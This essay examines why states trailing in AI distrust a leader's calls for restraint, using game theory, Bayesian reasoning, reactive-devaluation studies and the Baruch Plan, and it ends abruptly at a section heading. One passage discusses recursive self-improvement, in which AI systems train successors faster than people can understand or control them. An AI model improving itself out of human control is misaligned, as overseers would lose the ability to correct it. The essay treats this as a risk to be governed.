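# Why rivals read calls for AI restraint as containment, and what could make such calls credible

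## Why a trailing state may distrust a leader's call for restraint

A restraint proposal is any call to limit, slow, pause or ban a weapon or technology. Governments, companies and campaigners all make them. Most come with a shared-threat message: the technology endangers all sides alike, so all gain from limiting it. The United States sent such a message about atomic energy in 1946, when no other country had the bomb. The Soviet Union sent many during the Cold War. In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies called for slower progress in AI, when American models led the field.

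States that trail in a technology often see a leader's call for restraint as containment, a policy of keeping a rival from gaining power. The word comes from American strategy toward the Soviet Union after 1945, and Chinese newspapers and some Western writers now use it for American limits on China's technology. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the Biden administration's limits on China's access to advanced chips and expertise as a containment strategy. A government that sees a proposal this way may refuse it, or sign and cheat, even if the limit would have made its country safer. It may also be right about the leader's motives, since a leader can both fear a technology and want to stay ahead in it, and many probably do.

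### One limit, two effects

Suppose two states are developing the same technology, with the leader at level 10 and the trailing state at level 8. The leader improves by one level a year and the trailing state by two, because copying is quicker than inventing, so in two years both will be at level 12. From that level upward, the technology can cause an accident that ruins both states. The leader now proposes that both stop immediately. If they do, they avoid the accident, but the leader stays two levels ahead for as long as the freeze lasts, and the trailing state gives up the parity it was about to reach.

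Suppose the accident would do 100 units of harm to each state, and staying behind would do 10 to the trailing state. The trailing state then benefits from the freeze only if it puts the chance of an accident above 10 percent. The leader benefits even if that chance is zero, because the freeze preserves its lead. (Both sides also forgo whatever good the technology would have done, and if that loss is large enough, the leader will hesitate too.) So a leader who believes in the danger and one who does not could make the same proposal, and the trailing state learns very little from it. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk because the speaker faces no penalty for making it, sincere or not.

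Whether restraint preserves the lead depends largely on the terms. With a ceiling at level 11 instead of the freeze, both states would still avoid the accident, and the trailing state would erase the lead by reaching the ceiling six months after the leader.

### The ladder

The best-known image of this suspicion comes from Friedrich List, a German economist who wanted tariffs to protect his country's young industries. In *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), he argued that Britain had built up its manufacturing and shipping behind tariffs and navigation laws and then preached free trade to everyone else. He compared this to climbing to the top and kicking away the ladder so that nobody can follow. *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), by the economist Ha-Joon Chang, takes its title from List and argues that rich countries relied on tariffs and subsidies while catching up, and now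 press poor countries to do without them.

British free traders also said that their policy would benefit everyone, and List did not think them wrong in principle. He expected free trade to suit nations once they had reached the same level. He objected to the timing, and the same objection could just as well be made to a company that trained ever larger models for years and asks for limits as others catch up. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because Britain no longer needed its tariffs when it gave them up, whereas an AI company that slows its own research gives up something it is still using. A ban on selling advanced chips to a rival fits List's image of kicking away the ladder much better.

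Chinese writers on AI make the same accusation, mostly in other words. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, writes of "containing" China and of American "technological hegemony". An earlier commentary, Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025), adds "blockade" and "technological iron curtain". A longer study from Shanghai, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), uses the drier language of entry barriers and competitive advantage. None of the three mentions a ladder or uses "Cold War script", though "iron curtain" is also a Cold War image. Three English-language texts are a small sample, but containment, hegemony and blockade look like the standard terms. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst whom Qi interviewed,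 did express the idea behind the ladder image, saying that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down.

Many Chinese readers react differently. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that Chinese technology media warmly received an essay on AI risk by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, even though he is a prominent advocate of chip controls against China.

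### The security dilemma

Even two states that want only safety can come to distrust each other. John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis developed it in detail in 1978. No higher authority protects states, and no state can be sure of another's intentions, now or in the future. So when one arms for defence, the other sees the weapons but not the purpose and arms in turn, which leaves both less secure. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI makes that distinction hard to draw, since a model that finds flaws in software can help to patch them or to exploit them. Public statements can also deepen the distrust. Transformer recounts a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race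 for "global dominance". A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### Where the AI race stands in late 2026

The strongest AI models at the end of 2026 are American. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average.

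Other estimates for 2026 fall within that range or below it. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute, which assessed only cyber skills, found DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, level with leading American models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives the lowest figure, two to three months, in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

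The gap looks even smaller in percentages. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. China Daily also cites Bloomberg Intelligence, whose estimate fell from 15 percent early in the year to about 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September. A gap of 3 percent and a lag of eight months can both be right. The percentage compares test scores, which bunch together as models approach the maximum score. The lag is how long ago the leader's models were as good as the trailing state's are now, and each month of it represents more capability when progress speeds up.

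The choice of test matters at least as much. Analysts at the bank JPMorgan, whom Qi quotes, placed Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, close to the American frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind on harder work. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another 41 tasks, the models had to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the tasks on average.

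Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download, run and modify them. The top American companies mostly sell access and keep the parameters to themselves. DW traces the Chinese choice partly to American curbs on high-end chips, which pushed firms toward cheaper models that are good enough for most uses. According to China Daily, a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, in the 30 days to early October, when it handled about 85 trillion tokens (small chunks of text). Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American champions and dozens of strong Chinese developers. A limit on AI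 would have to apply to all of those developers, and nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public.

The United States still leads in AI investment and chips. Caixin Global (2026), summarising the Stanford index, reports $285.9 billion in private American AI investment and 50 leading American models to China's 30. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told China Daily that China still has to catch up in high-end chips and basic AI architecture.

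These figures don't show how far apart the two countries would be under a limit. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). If the derived part is large, a US slowdown would also slow China and the United States would keep its lead, but if the home-grown part is large, China would catch up.

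### Pacing and recursive self-improvement

The current proposals are mostly about pacing, which means slowing improvements in frontier AI capabilities without stopping development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

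Amodei's main reason for urgency is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement. It starts as ordinary engineering. A model writes code and runs experiments under human direction, which speeds up work on the next model, which is then better at the same job. In the final stage, models design and train their successors by themselves, and Amodei fears that their capabilities would then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand and control them. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that models could reach this stage within two years. Fudan University notes the company's main evidence, which is that its model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged as of May, up from under 10 percent before early 2025.

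Recursive self-improvement poses a second threat to a trailing state. If AI research compounds, a lead of a few months could become one that nobody can close. A binding limit on recursive self-improvement might therefore remove the leader's best chance of getting permanently ahead, so the trailing state has a reason to want one.

A suspicious reader can also find support in Amodei's essays. He wrote in September that pacing would gain time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he asked for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, rejected a complete pause, and wanted coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

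### Effect, motive and danger

Arguments about such proposals often conflate three claims: that the limit would preserve the leader's advantage, that the proposer meant it to, and that the danger is unreal or much exaggerated. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

Freezing the leader at level 10 and its rival at level 8 preserves the lead, even if the leader was concerned only about the accident. A leader may also propose a ceiling in order to stay ahead, then miscalculate and see the rival catch up beneath it. Self-interest doesn't settle whether the danger is real, since a leader who stands to gain from restraint may still be right about the danger and a disinterested one may be wrong.

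Li Yong, a trade researcher in Qi's article, dismisses talk of runaway AI as a packaged narrative that capital uses to protect its own interests. This claim about motive doesn't show whether the danger is real, though a reader could easily think it rules the danger out.

Fudan University's study covers the effect of a pause, Anthropic's motive and the danger itself. On effect, it relays the view that a pause would raise barriers to new entrants and extend Anthropic's advantage. On motive, it notes that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, 2026, soon after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and published its warning three days later. The timing is suggestive, but a company that was sincerely worried and also planning a share sale could have acted on the same dates. On danger, the study cites two Western AI researchers, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun.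 Marcus objected that Anthropic had shown faster programming tools under human supervision, which is a long way from machines improving themselves. Anthropic could be sincere even if he is right about that evidence. If the speed-up that Amodei described in September lasts, it would answer part of Marcus's objection, whatever Anthropic hoped to gain.

Americans have raised the same suspicions. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of citing risk to win government protection for its position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) grants that the concern expressed by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is genuine, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic is currently winning the race.

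The record on motive is mixed. Anthropic wants time for safety, but it also openly wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. Testifying to the US Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) faulted the Biden administration for not doing enough to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI", and called access to advanced chips the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

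A trailing state can gain from a deal even if the leader's motives are no purer than that. If its own scientists judge the danger high enough, a limit that leaves it behind may still be worth signing, as in the example with the 10 percent threshold. The leader's motives still bear on whether it will comply once the limit begins to hurt, what it will ask for next, and whether it will ever lift the restrictions it has already imposed, none of which the text of an agreement can settle.

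## How a rival infers motive from a proposal

A trailing state can't observe a leader's motives, so it has to work back to them from what the leader says and does. Bayes' rule is the standard account of how that reasoning should go. The state starts with a prior, the probability it assigns to a claim before new evidence arrives. It then compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false, and multiplies:

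odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

The rival wants to know whether the leader is sincere, meaning that it fears the technology and would keep an agreement to limit it. For now, the only alternative considered is a containing leader, which wants the rival to stop but would itself keep racing. Both kinds of leader have reason to warn that the technology endangers everyone. If they are equally likely to issue the warning, whether that likelihood is 100% or 50%, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the warning doesn't change the rival's belief. Louder or more frequent warnings don't change it either, as long as both kinds of leader are equally likely to issue them.

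The rival may still learn something about the danger from the warning. If it comes with experiments they can repeat, the rival's own scientists can judge the results without trusting whoever issued the warning.

### Acts that a containing leader would avoid

To change the rival's mind, the leader has to do something that a containing leader probably wouldn't. A step separates sincere leaders from containing ones perfectly if a sincere leader would give up less by taking it than the rival's trust is worth to that leader, and a containing leader would give up more. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, and call it pooling when both kinds of leader act alike.

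An expensive gesture doesn't by itself show whether a leader sincerely wants restraint or wants to contain a rival. A lavish summit costs the same either way. A containing leader might even be more willing to pay for it, because tricking the rival into stopping could be worth more to that leader than honest cooperation is to a sincere one. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that states can reassure each other if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Giving up part of a lead should meet this condition, since a containing leader is trying to protect that lead.

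Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He used "signals" for statements or acts that honest and dishonest states can produce about equally easily, and "indices" for evidence that seems too hard to fake or too much a part of the state's character. *Robert Jervis*, a profile in a political science journal, traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's work on credible threats and Erving Goffman's on how people present themselves in everyday life. A government's conduct at home can serve as an index because the government usually has domestic reasons for it. When Gamal Abdel Nasser cracked down on Egyptian Communists in 1958, for instance, American officials became more willing to repair relations with him. But a state that knows which indices its rival watches may start to stage them if it has the means.

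Costs can also fall at different times. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished sinking costs from tying hands. Leaders sink costs by accepting a loss at the outset, as when they mobilise troops. They tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, typically because their own public would punish them. Leaders proposing a limit on AI could sink costs by dismantling a data centre, or tie their hands with a statute that imposes heavy penalties for exceeding the limit, provided they couldn't quietly repeal it.

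Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due over time, like the upkeep of a permanent inspectorate. The leader incurs reducible costs at the outset but can recover some of them by doing what it promised, as with a deposit. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

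Diplomatic statements can sometimes carry information even when making them requires no sacrifice. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* starts from the fact that a threat over one important issue can damage relations on many others. A state that cares little about the issue has reason to avoid that risk, so a threat is evidence that the state cares. Calls for mutual restraint seldom carry such a risk, because a rival who disbelieves one can carry on as before.

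### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A trailing rival puts the chance that the leader is sincere at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The leader then makes a sacrifice, such as opening its most advanced laboratories to foreign inspectors. A sincere leader would do this with probability 0.6, and one seeking containment with probability 0.1. Since the step is six times as likely from a sincere leader, the odds rise to 6 to 4, and the rival now puts the chance of sincerity at 0.6. Another step with the same probabilities would multiply the odds by six again, to 36 to 4, and raise that chance to 0.9.

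| What the leader does | Chance if sincere | Chance if containing | Rival's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Declines to take a costly step | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Takes one costly step | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Takes another, independent step | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A rival should count two steps as separate evidence of motive only if they are independent, meaning that a leader seeking containment who has taken one is no more likely to take the other as a result. If a single law requires the leader to take both steps, the rival should count them once.

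Whether the rival should then hold back depends on what it could gain or lose. Suppose it gets 10 if both sides restrain themselves, −20 if it restrains itself alone, 6 if it races while the leader holds back, and 0 if both race. The leader will hold back if it is sincere and race if it aims to contain the rival. If p is the probability the rival assigns to the leader being sincere, restraint is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 6p. Restraint is the better choice only when p is above 20/24, or about 0.83.

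After one step that requires a sacrifice from the leader, the rival is still right to refuse, even though it thinks the leader is probably sincere. It puts the probability of sincerity at 0.6, which makes restraint worth −2 and racing worth 3.6. After a second step, restraint is worth 7 and racing 5.4, so the rival should accept. A more suspicious rival, who starts with a probability of 0.05, would need three steps.

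Verification can partly substitute for trust. If inspectors would catch a cheating leader early enough to cut the rival's loss from 20 to 4, the threshold drops to 0.5 and a single step is enough.

### Leaders who want both safety and a lead

Real proposers often fall between the two types. Anthropic, for example, openly wants both safety and an American lead. In the example, the rival could keep the 0.2 for a sincere leader and split the other 0.8 equally between a mixed-motive leader and a containing one. If the costly step requires giving up money and privacy but none of the lead, a mixed-motive leader would take it as readily as a sincere one. After seeing the step, the rival should put the chance of a sincere leader at 0.3, a mixed-motive leader at 0.6 and a containing leader at 0.1.

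The rival has nearly ruled out pure containment, but it still thinks the leader most likely wants to stay ahead. Whether it should accept depends on what a mixed-motive leader would do. If such a leader would keep the agreement, the chance that the leader holds back is 0.9, well above the threshold. If such a leader would cheat, the chance is only 0.3.

The rival therefore needs to know whether the leader would rather both sides stop than race on alone. Even a very ambitious leader may prefer to stop together if it is frightened enough of an accident. But that preference may not last: a leader that is content with a limit while two levels ahead may want to drop it once the gap closes. The rival could learn more from a step that reduces the leader's lead, since this would show roughly how much of the lead the leader would give up for safety. A refusal wouldn't prove that the leader's fear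 was fake, because the leader might value that part of its lead more than the added safety.

### Building trust in stages

Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) develops the threshold idea into a theory of reassurance. He defines trust as the probability that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Each state has a minimum level of trust, like the 0.83 in the example, below which cooperating is too dangerous. His central claim is that states that want only security can always reach that level eventually, however little they trust each other at first.

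*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out the payoffs for a game with two rounds. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and the stakes may be smaller in the first round than in the second. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other player, while a hostile player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. Either type gets −1 if exploited and 0 if both players defect. Both types lose equally when their cooperation isn't returned, but only a hostile player does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating in return. A benign player is therefore always a little more willing to cooperate.

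This difference shows only if the first-round stakes fall within a certain range. If they are too low, hostile players also cooperate so that they can cheat later, when they would gain more. If they are too high, frightened benign players defect too. Within the range, only benign players cooperate, so a single cooperative move identifies a player as benign. With these payoffs and a starting trust of 0.2, the range runs from 40 to about 67 percent of the second-round stakes. At a starting trust of 0.05, it shrinks to between 10 and about 11 percent. Kydd is right that a suitable range always exists, but a deeply distrustful pair would have to set the first-round stakes almost exactly right.

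Scholars known as offensive realists think that states can hardly ever do this. They argue that governments must assume the worst about each other's intentions, because any signal safe enough for a frightened state to send is also safe enough for a hostile one. To test these competing views, Yoder and Haynes had people play Kydd's game in a laboratory. Benign players recognised each other best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted. But they cooperated much less often than his theory implies, and low initial trust hurt them more than it predicts. Even after the clearest signals, players remained quite unsure whom they were facing, although they knew the exact payoffs, which governments don't.

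Cooperation in the first round is also an imperfect signal, because a state might cooperate for an immediate benefit and reassure others only incidentally. A rival looking at a real concession has to ask whether the leader would have made it anyway.

### Reactive devaluation

People also depart from Bayes' rule in ways that have little to do with stakes. One is reactive devaluation, the habit of rating an offer lower because an adversary made it. The psychologists Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and colleagues showed American pedestrians a plan for nuclear disarmament, varying only its supposed author. Under the plan, both superpowers would immediately halve their long-range weapons, then make further cuts until none were left early in the twenty-first century. Ross (1995) reports in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* that 90 percent of respondents thought the plan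 even-handed or good for the United States when it was attributed to President Reagan, 80 percent when it was attributed to unnamed policy analysts, and 44 percent when it was attributed to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

In January 1986, Gorbachev called for nuclear disarmament by the year 2000, as von Hippel (2026) describes in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the proposal surprised the Reagan administration, which argued about it for more than a month and then answered only the opening part.

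The group found a similar pattern at Stanford University, where students were pressing the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. Students compared two compromises. Stanford would either immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African military or police, or set a deadline and sell all the shares if it passed without reform. Students tended to see whichever compromise Stanford seemed ready to grant as the smaller concession. Among those who read that Stanford was about to choose the deadline, 85 percent called the immediate sale the bigger concession, compared with 40 percent of those who read that it was about to choose the immediate sale and 69 percent of those who read nothing about its plans.

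Later work on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict used real peace plans. In *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) gave Israeli Jews a plan written by the Israeli government. They liked it less when they believed Palestinians had written it. Both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. An adversary's reaction to a proposal can also change how people judge it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Israeli Jews read about a compromise their own side had offered, and viewed it more favorably when they read that the Palestinians had rejected it.

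One survey found no sign of reactive devaluation, but it is weak evidence against the effect. In the spring of 2006, interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, an unofficial peace plan, and asked them to imagine polls of Israeli and Palestinian opinion. When the imaginary poll showed that most Israelis backed the plan, 57 percent of respondents said they would vote for it, compared with 39 percent when it showed that most Israelis opposed it. Palestinian support made no measurable difference. Respondents did seem to prefer a balanced deal. When the two polls matched, 55 percent would vote for the plan, compared with 46 percent when they didn't, apparently because respondents doubted that a lopsided agreement would last. However, the imaginary polls barely changed what people believed about Palestinian opinion, and the survey varied who supported the plan, not who wrote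 it.

Part of the gap in the Reagan survey may also come from fondness for one's own side. Analysts scored 10 points below Reagan, though nobody had reason to see them as enemies. Curhan, Neale and Ross (2002), in *Dynamic Valuation*, had people negotiate a student loan face to face and found that they came to like their own proposals. The gap between the analysts and Gorbachev, still 36 points, is therefore the better measure of distrust.

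### The bad-faith image

A government can hold a picture of its adversary that survives almost any evidence. Ole Holsti's *The belief system and national images* (1962) examines one such picture, held by John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959. Holsti went through over 400 documents and scored what Dulles said about Soviet hostility, strength, success and general character. When Dulles thought the Soviet Union had become less hostile, he tended to attribute the change to weakness or failure. For example, when Moscow announced a large cut in its army in 1956, he attributed it to economic need. His opinion of the Soviet character hardly changed. Scholars call this an inherent bad faith image, because the person who holds it can explain every friendly act without trusting the adversary any more than before.

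Jervis suggested in "Hypotheses on Misperception" (1968) that the more ambiguous the evidence, the more an observer's existing theory shapes how he reads it. A call for restraint in a new technology is highly ambiguous, as the opening example of the leader at level 10 showed, so a rival's old image of the proposer should strongly affect how it reads the call.

Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* concludes that Dulles and President Eisenhower did revise their view of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but only in 1956, after three years of change following Stalin's death. This is compatible with Holsti's scores if Dulles came to believe that the Soviet Union had changed, but not that it had become good. For a leader hoping to reassure a rival, a three-year delay could be nearly as bad as no change at all, especially with a technology that moves as fast as AI.

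It also matters whose belief the leader is trying to change. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) argues that political leaders and intelligence agencies pay attention to different indicators of an adversary's intentions, partly because of personal bias and partly because of organisational habit. A step that persuades a president may therefore not persuade his analysts. Lin and Ralston (2026) made a similar distinction when they surveyed American foreign policy experts and the American public separately on how threatening they found China and what signals from Beijing might reassure them.

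### When it is reasonable to discount an offer

It can be reasonable to rate an offer lower because an adversary made it. People usually check that a plan suits them before proposing it, and where interests conflict, a plan that suits one side is more likely to hurt the other. Few of the pedestrians surveyed could have worked out how halving long-range missiles would affect the nuclear balance, so the author's name may have been their best evidence. If we treat the survey's percentages as probabilities, attributing the plan to Gorbachev instead of the analysts cut the odds that it was fair from 4 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1. This fivefold drop is large, but an American could have defended it at the time.

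Soviet officials also had grounds for discounting American proposals. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States used the language of strategic stability, in which neither side gains from striking first, while seeking an advantage. In the arms talks of the 1970s, it tried to limit Soviet numerical strength while leaving its own lead in advanced technology unrestricted, and it continued this competitive approach under Reagan and George H. W. Bush. A Soviet analyst who looked for an American advantage behind talk of "stability" would have been reading the evidence well, and would have erred only in concluding that a treaty that helped the United States must harm the Soviet Union.

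That further conclusion is often false, even in bitter conflicts. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025) measured how representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians valued the elements of possible peace deals. Of 256 combinations, both groups preferred 55 to the status quo. Someone who rejected every deal the other side liked would have rejected all 55.

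The author's name should also matter less as the terms become clearer. An expert who can calculate how a limit would affect each side has little need to infer its effects from who proposed it. This makes the Israeli results with real plans more troubling than the pedestrian survey, since respondents could read the actual terms and still rated them lower because of the author's name. They may have had sensible worries about hidden drawbacks or the other side's compliance, so even these experiments can't cleanly separate bias from inference.

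Bayes' rule does imply that if an act would raise the rival's belief, its absence must lower it. In the invented example, the rival should expect the leader to take the costly step with probability 0.2, which would raise belief to 0.6, and to decline with probability 0.8, which would lower it to 0.1. The weighted average is 0.2, the original prior. An observer who treats refusal as proof of hostility and acceptance as proof of cunning breaks the rule, because his belief would fall either way.

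Dulles could have escaped this charge. If he thought that a weak but hostile Soviet Union was as likely to cut its army as a friendly one, the cut gave him no evidence about Soviet character, and he was right not to change his mind. But some other act should then have been able to change it, and he should have been able to name that act beforehand. The same applies to Chinese readers of American proposals on AI. An official in Beijing who distrusts Amodei's call for pacing because Amodei also wants to keep export controls is reasoning from the proposal's terms. If the official would distrust the call as much without the controls, he needs another reason.

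## The Baruch Plan and Open Skies: who gives up what first

The order in which the parties give things up, and how much inspectors may see, can make an arms agreement look like a trap even to a state that likes its goal. The United States ran into trouble over both. In 1946 it offered to give up the atomic bomb, which no other country had, and in 1955 it offered to let Soviet aircraft photograph its territory. The Soviet Union refused both offers.

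### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson took advice from a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants doubted that inspectors alone could police atomic energy, because making reactor fuel and making bombs require many of the same steps. They proposed that an international authority own and run everything dangerous, from uranium mines to the plants that produce bomb material. Any such plant run by anyone else would then be a violation, so inspectors would not need to work out what it was for.

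At first the consultants left out any timetable for the American handover. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes how Acheson's committee made them add one. Vannevar Bush, a committee member, argued that the United States was demobilising fast while the Soviet Union kept its large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted the stages to show where Americans would stand if someone double-crossed them. The consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan. They gave in partly because somebody else would have written the section if they had refused.

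*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, set out the stages. The international authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them, which meant sending its staff into other countries. The United States would disclose some theory early on and practical knowledge only as the authority needed it. Negotiators would decide later when it would hand over its bombs, stockpiles and plants. If the scheme collapsed on the way, according to the report, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", because the existing plants would still be on American soil. Acheson's covering letter added that the plan didn't oblige the United States to stop making bombs when the authority began work.

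The consultants wrote those assurances for Americans, but the government published the report in March 1946, so Soviet officials could read it too. Soviet diplomats quoted the covering letter for years. According to the United Nations record, another delegate complained in a later General Assembly debate that they kept quoting it out of context.

The same report also contains good evidence against the charge that the plan was meant to freeze the American lead. The consultants expected the monopoly to end within five to 20 years whatever happened, and accepted that their plan would probably end it sooner. Once the plan was fully in operation, no country would own bombs or the means of making them, and the authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country gained much by seizing those on its own territory. The Soviet Union could have found that final arrangement acceptable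 and still doubted that the United States would ever let it take effect.

### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch kept the international authority but dropped its outright ownership of mines, which mining executives opposed, and relied more on licences and inspection. When one of his aides said he preferred inspection to ownership, Acheson warned that the Russians would never accept inspection as the main safeguard.

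Baruch's biggest change was to demand that no veto protect a state that broke its atomic promises (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946, reproduced by Atomic Archive). Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against a violator. Baruch argued that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed adding sanctions, which they thought unworkable. Since the ultimate sanction was war, by accepting the plan the Soviet Union would have agreed in advance to let other countries authorise a war against it. American officials had insisted on their own veto when they negotiated the Charter, because they wouldn't let anyone else order American troops into action.

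Baruch said only in general terms when the United States would disarm. It would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how once the parties had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments. He gave no date and no test for whether the system was effective, and he made the whole commitment subject to American constitutional processes. Over the next two years the commission's majority added only that the United States should dispose of its bombs when the safeguards gave security to every participating state.

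Less than a month after the speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Wu thinks the test may have cast doubt on American pledges. Pausing testing or production during the talks would have been an early sacrifice that could distinguish a sincere leader from one trying to contain its rivals. Bush would have objected that a pause weakened the main American counterweight to the Soviet army.

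### Gromyko's reversal

On June 19, five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. All states would sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy any they had within three months, and pass domestic laws to punish violators. One committee would consider how to exchange scientific information, and another how to make sure states complied.

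| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Opening step | Survey and control of raw materials | Ban on atomic weapons |
| Inspection | Begins with the authority's early work | Left for a committee to work out |
| American bombs | Go once the control system is effective | Go within three months |
| Punishment | No Security Council veto | Veto stays |
| Who is exposed if the deal breaks early | Soviet Union | United States |

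Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so the Soviet Union would have been giving a promise that nobody could yet check. Soviet negotiators acknowledged that an agreement on control might never follow the ban. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure that others couldn't arm. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), had already dismissed the Soviet offer in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* as "thoroughly disingenuous", a bid for moral leadership that avoided the real issue of inspection. He then suggested that the United States recapture the moral high ground by offering to discuss the control of all weapons, which is close to what he accused the Soviets of doing.

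Each government wanted the other to take the risk of a broken deal. Suppose a trailing state must open its sites and stop its weapons programme before the leader disarms. The trailing state loses 10 units by doing so and gains 25 if the leader then disarms. It ends up 15 ahead if the leader follows through and 10 behind if the leader backs out, so it should agree only if it thinks the chance of the leader following through is above 40 percent. Now suppose the two sides divide the bargain into five rounds, and in each round the trailing state gives up 2 and then receives 5. It loses 2 if the leader backs out in the first round, but if the leader backs out later, it has already received more than it gave. It can now accept if it thinks the chance of the leader completing the deal is above about 12 percent.

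Atomic weapons were hard to divide in this way. If the United States had scrapped half its bombs, it would still have been the only country with any. Some concessions are also easier to reverse than others. If the deal had failed after a survey of Soviet uranium, the Americans would have kept the maps, whereas a country that has dismantled its bombs can build more if it keeps the plants and the skilled people. But Western Europe would have been exposed to nearby Soviet armies while the Americans rebuilt. A similar problem arises when one side offers to cancel weapons it has only planned in return for the removal of weapons the other has already deployed, as the United States did with its zero option in 1981.

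### What Moscow said and what it was building

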